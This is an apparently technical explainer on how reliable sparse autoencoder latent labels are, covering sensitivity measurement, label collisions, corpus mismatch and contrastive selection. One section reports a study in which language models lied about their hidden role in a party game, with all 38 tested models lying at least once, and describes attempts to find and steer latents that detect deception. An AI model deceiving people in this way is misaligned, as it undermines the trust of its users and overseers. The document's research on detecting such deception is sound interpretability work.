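An explainer normally works from text on which the latent is active, so it has no information about what the latent misses. Someone who reads the label "harmful requests" may assume the latent is active on all harmful requests, when it might be active on only half of them. Tian, Tian and Hu call this fraction the latent's sensitivity and measure it without using a label.

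1. They search two million tokens of text for passages that activate the latent and keep 15 of them. Ten have the highest activations, and five come from a sample that favours stronger activations. Each excerpt includes ten tokens on either side of the active one.
2. GPT-4.1-mini reads the 15 excerpts and writes ten new texts that share their common properties and vary in the same ways. For a latent that is active on mentions of watermelon, one new text might be a list of ingredients for a sorbet.
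3. They run the new texts through the model. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it is active.

The test uses examples rather than the label, so a wrong label can't lower the result. However, the new texts can still lack whatever the examples have in common.

The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents, 2,061 had enough examples and were still active on at least 90% of their shortened excerpts. Automatic labels for 1,347 of these scored 0.9 or higher, which would normally count as a success. But 82 of the 1,347 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had 0.2 or less, and eight were inactive on every new text. Chance can't explain so many low scores, even with only ten texts per latent, because about two latents would score 0.5 or lower if all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.9.

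The new texts might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters saw 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent. They judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate theirs, and called only one of the 62 unrelated.

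A few generated texts may fail to activate the latent because the word meant to activate it appears too early. In about 30% of the texts, that word came after five or fewer tokens, so the model had little context for it. These texts failed more often than the others. Tian and colleagues think this might explain three of the eight latents with zero sensitivity.

The filters have a bigger effect on how far the result generalises. They removed rare latents and those that need a long context, so the 6% applies to the more common and simpler ones. In a separate collection of 112 smaller autoencoders, applying the 90% rule raised the average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The excluded latents may still be reliable, because shortening their examples may have removed the context they respond to.

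Sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope autoencoders with 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after adjusting for how often latents are active, and also appeared in all seven types of autoencoder in the collection of smaller ones. Absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, would produce gaps of this kind. A larger autoencoder may therefore contain a latent with exactly the right label that is inactive on more of the texts the label describes.

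### Labels from web text, latents on chat prompts

Many autoencoders are trained and labelled using a base model's activations on web text, but researchers often apply them to a chat model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, applied a Gemma Scope autoencoder trained on the base Gemma 2 2B to a chat model. Before looking at any results, the researchers checked how well it reconstructed the chat model's activations and found an acceptable relative error of 0.18.

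The last formatting token of the prompt was an exception. Its reconstruction error on another measure was 0.87, compared with 0.34 for ordinary content. The researchers treat this only as an indication, since it comes from five prompts, three of them identical. Even so, labels based on web text may poorly describe what a latent's activation means on this token, where the model may be preparing its answer.

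Labels can also point to the wrong part of a conversation. Some latents in the study reflected which of two actions the agent was about to take, and therefore how its reply would begin. Neuronpedia labels them "questions and inquiries" and "certainty or doubt". A reader would expect the first label to refer to a question the user had asked, not to the model's next action. The study includes such labels "as color rather than evidence".

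Changing the corpus can leave a latent with hardly any examples. To find about 250 latents that were active enough to label, van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 at random for Pythia-160M but 2,000 for Apertus-8B, where they required a peak activation above 100. They accepted latents with only one sufficiently active passage in a corpus, so some labels are based on fewer than the intended ten passages. Researchers running a chat study can do a simple check by collecting a latent's strongest activations on their own prompts and seeing whether the published label still fits.

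### One label for many latents

An accurate label may not identify a latent, because other latents can have the same label. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often this happens in a public collection of labels that researchers wrote by hand for 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The collection has only 235 distinct labels. 593 of the latents (82%) share their label with at least one other, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

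McCann also measures how much uncertainty remains once a person knows the label. If label $a$ belongs to $n_a$ of the $N$ latents, the average remaining uncertainty is

$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Singling out one of 722 latents takes 9.5 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents. The label "Plural nouns", shared by 101 latents, accounts for $\tfrac{101}{722}\log_2 101 = 0.93$ bits, about a third of the remaining uncertainty.

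These figures combine two models and many autoencoders. The 101 "plural nouns" latents are spread over 18 combinations of layer and component (the paper's text calls them 18 layers), an average of between five and six per combination, so someone searching a single autoencoder would face only a handful of candidates. A label that recurs in different layers isn't necessarily a bad one, because a model may represent plurals at many stages of its processing. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers, and the other 46 repeat only within one layer.

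The latents are also clearly not a random sample. They come from Sparse Feature Circuits, a project that traces which latents work together to produce a behaviour, and McCann's description of the data doesn't explain how they were chosen. The 15 most common labels, which cover 326 latents, all concern singular and plural, grammatical gender, or the words "he" and "she". One would expect this if most of the latents came from studies of subject-verb agreement and pronoun choice in models. Random latents would cover far more subjects and probably share fewer labels, so the 82% is weak evidence about a whole autoencoder. The total is also slightly unclear, since McCann starts with 470 and 277 latents and mentions one duplicate, which would leave 746.

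McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more than human ones but hasn't measured this. Counting identical labels might suggest the opposite, because an explainer that writes full sentences will rarely produce the same one twice, even for two latents that respond to the same thing. The human labels average three words and omit details the researchers knew about. For example, notes on some "plural nouns" latents restrict them to algebra or scientific text. For 39 of the 70 latents with notes, the notes include qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

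McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its latent from other latents active on many of the same texts. A judge rates how well the label fits two texts, one on which only the labelled latent is active and one on which only the other latent is active. The score is the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher rating. If "plural nouns" fits both latents equally well, the score will be about 0.5, however well the label does on random passages.

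McCann hasn't run this test, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar one. Its judges see random inactive passages and up to 50 passages in which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of latents that share it, which takes less work but is easier to defeat. It would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, while a latent labelled "nouns in the plural" would keep its full score.

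### Searching labels or comparing texts

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a paper on image models, distinguishes finding the concept for a given latent from finding the latents for a given concept. Searching labels uses answers to the first task to solve the second. This works only if the explainer identified the concept, used words that the researcher thinks to search for, and described activations that also occur in the researcher's texts. Contrastive selection doesn't depend on these conditions, but it needs good texts.

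DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried both routes for deception. They first had models play a party game in which the hidden leader of one team does best by lying about its role. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. They then looked up Gemma Scope latents with relevant labels, including 14971 ("deception and betrayal") and 6442 ("deception and manipulation"). Most stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only latent 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

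The labels may still be accurate for ordinary text. There is no obvious reason why a latent that is active on stories of betrayal would also be active when a model falsely writes "I am a Snail", as Llama 3.3 70B did in one version of the game. The label "deception" doesn't distinguish text about lying from text that is itself a lie. Steering Llama with latents that had deception-related labels, in either direction, didn't stop the lies, but turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

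For the contrast route, DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information. They ranked latents by the difference in mean activation between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The top latents have labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". DeLeeuw and colleagues see these labels as a sign of meaningful patterns in ethical decisions, but the labels suggest a simpler difference, that one group contained more detail about trading. The labelled latents also belong to Llama 8B, while the 70B model made the decisions. DeLeeuw and colleagues found no convincing latent for deception by either route, and they call their results preliminary. They report no firing rates for the latents from the label search.

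*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of those labels. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that included it. The ordinary contrast texts were the Gemma model's own responses to other instructions, and the test set also had harder ones that used a related word in a different sense.

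They then measured how well the latent with that label separated the two groups. As an alternative, they chose the latent with the highest AUROC on 144 labelled training texts and scored it on about 72 new ones.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent with the published label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
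| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The latent whose label names the concept ranks a text with the concept above one without it only about 70% of the time, compared with 92% for the latent chosen using texts. For most concepts, the labelled latent is probably not the best detector in its autoencoder.

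Label errors alone don't explain the gap. A correct label can belong to a latent with low sensitivity, and GPT-4o mini may have interpreted a vague label differently from the explainer. For Gemma 2 2B, Wu and colleagues also used base-model autoencoders on chat text, but this mismatch can't be the main cause, because the labelled latents did worse on Gemma 2 9B, where the autoencoder was made for the chat model. The paper also describes pooling inconsistently, as a maximum over tokens in its methods and a mean in its results.

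The figure of 0.917 also warrants caution, because counting words does just as well. A latent that responds to one typical word could therefore score high without tracking the concept in general. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contain the concept and Gemma wrote the others, so a latent for GPT-4o mini's style could also do well in selection. The harder contrast texts, which GPT-4o mini also wrote, should lower such a latent's test score, but they make up only part of the test set.

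Choosing latents with texts did not improve steering. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, latents chosen with texts averaged 0.157 and those chosen by their labels averaged 0.165. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the labels, which tend to describe single words rather than more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen present their Stack Exchange method as a partial rebuttal. They match latents to tags with a version of the F1 score that treats each tag as applying to one post in 1,000:

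$$F1=\frac{2p}{2p+(1-p)+999\,q}$$

where $p$ is the latent's firing rate on posts with the tag and $q$ its rate on posts without it. A latent with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.02, while one with rates of 0.4 and 0 scores 0.57, so the method strongly prefers latents that are rarely active elsewhere. They also required a minimum effect on the output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though prompting remained better.

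Unlike Wu and colleagues, who needed a latent for every concept on their list, Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without a good match, so their results answer a different question. When they tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with the original benchmark. When they steered with their selected latents but judged the output by the Neuronpedia labels, the selected latents still beat random ones. So some published labels are good enough for steering, and comparing labelled texts can help find them.

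Contrastive selection inherits any errors in the labels of the texts. Kantamneni and colleagues used CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, and found latent 369585, which seems to respond to ungrammatical text. Its AUROC on test sentences was only 0.76, but some of its apparent errors were errors in the dataset. Many of the sentences that activated it looked ungrammatical despite being labelled grammatical, and a further check suggested that 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did better than classifiers trained on many latents or on the model's full activations.

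### When the label names something else

Suppose a researcher selects a latent because it is more active on deceptive texts than on honest ones, and then finds that its label is "apologies". The label may be wrong, or deceptive texts may simply contain more apologies. To find out, the researcher can collect texts for all four combinations. A seller who hides a fault without apologising is one example of deception alone, and a sincere apology for a late delivery is one of an apology alone. The invented firing rates are:

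| | With an apology | Without an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Honest | 0.86 | 0.02 |

If 70% of the deceptive texts and 10% of the honest texts in the original sets contained an apology, the latent's firing rates there were

$$0.7\times0.90+0.3\times0.12=0.666 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times0.86+0.9\times0.02=0.104$$

The difference of 0.56 would make the latent look like a good detector of deception. But in the table, deception raises the firing rate by only 0.04 among texts with an apology and 0.10 among texts without one, an average of 0.07. An apology raises it by 0.78 among deceptive texts and 0.84 among honest ones, an average of 0.81. Apologies were 60 percentage points more common in the deceptive set, which accounts for $0.6\times0.81=0.49$ of the original difference, so the label is right and the contrast set was badly matched.

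The small effect of deception may not be real. With 50 texts in each group, the standard error of the average is about 0.04, so 0.07 is less than two standard errors from zero. With 200 texts in each group, the same effect would be more than three standard errors from zero. The four groups should also be similar in length, topic and authorship, or the check will introduce new confounds.

If the latent were instead active on 90% of the deceptive texts with an apology and on 2% of each other group, the original contrast would have given a difference of 0.62, almost the same as before. But the latent would then respond to insincere apologies, so neither "deception" nor "apologies" would be an accurate label.
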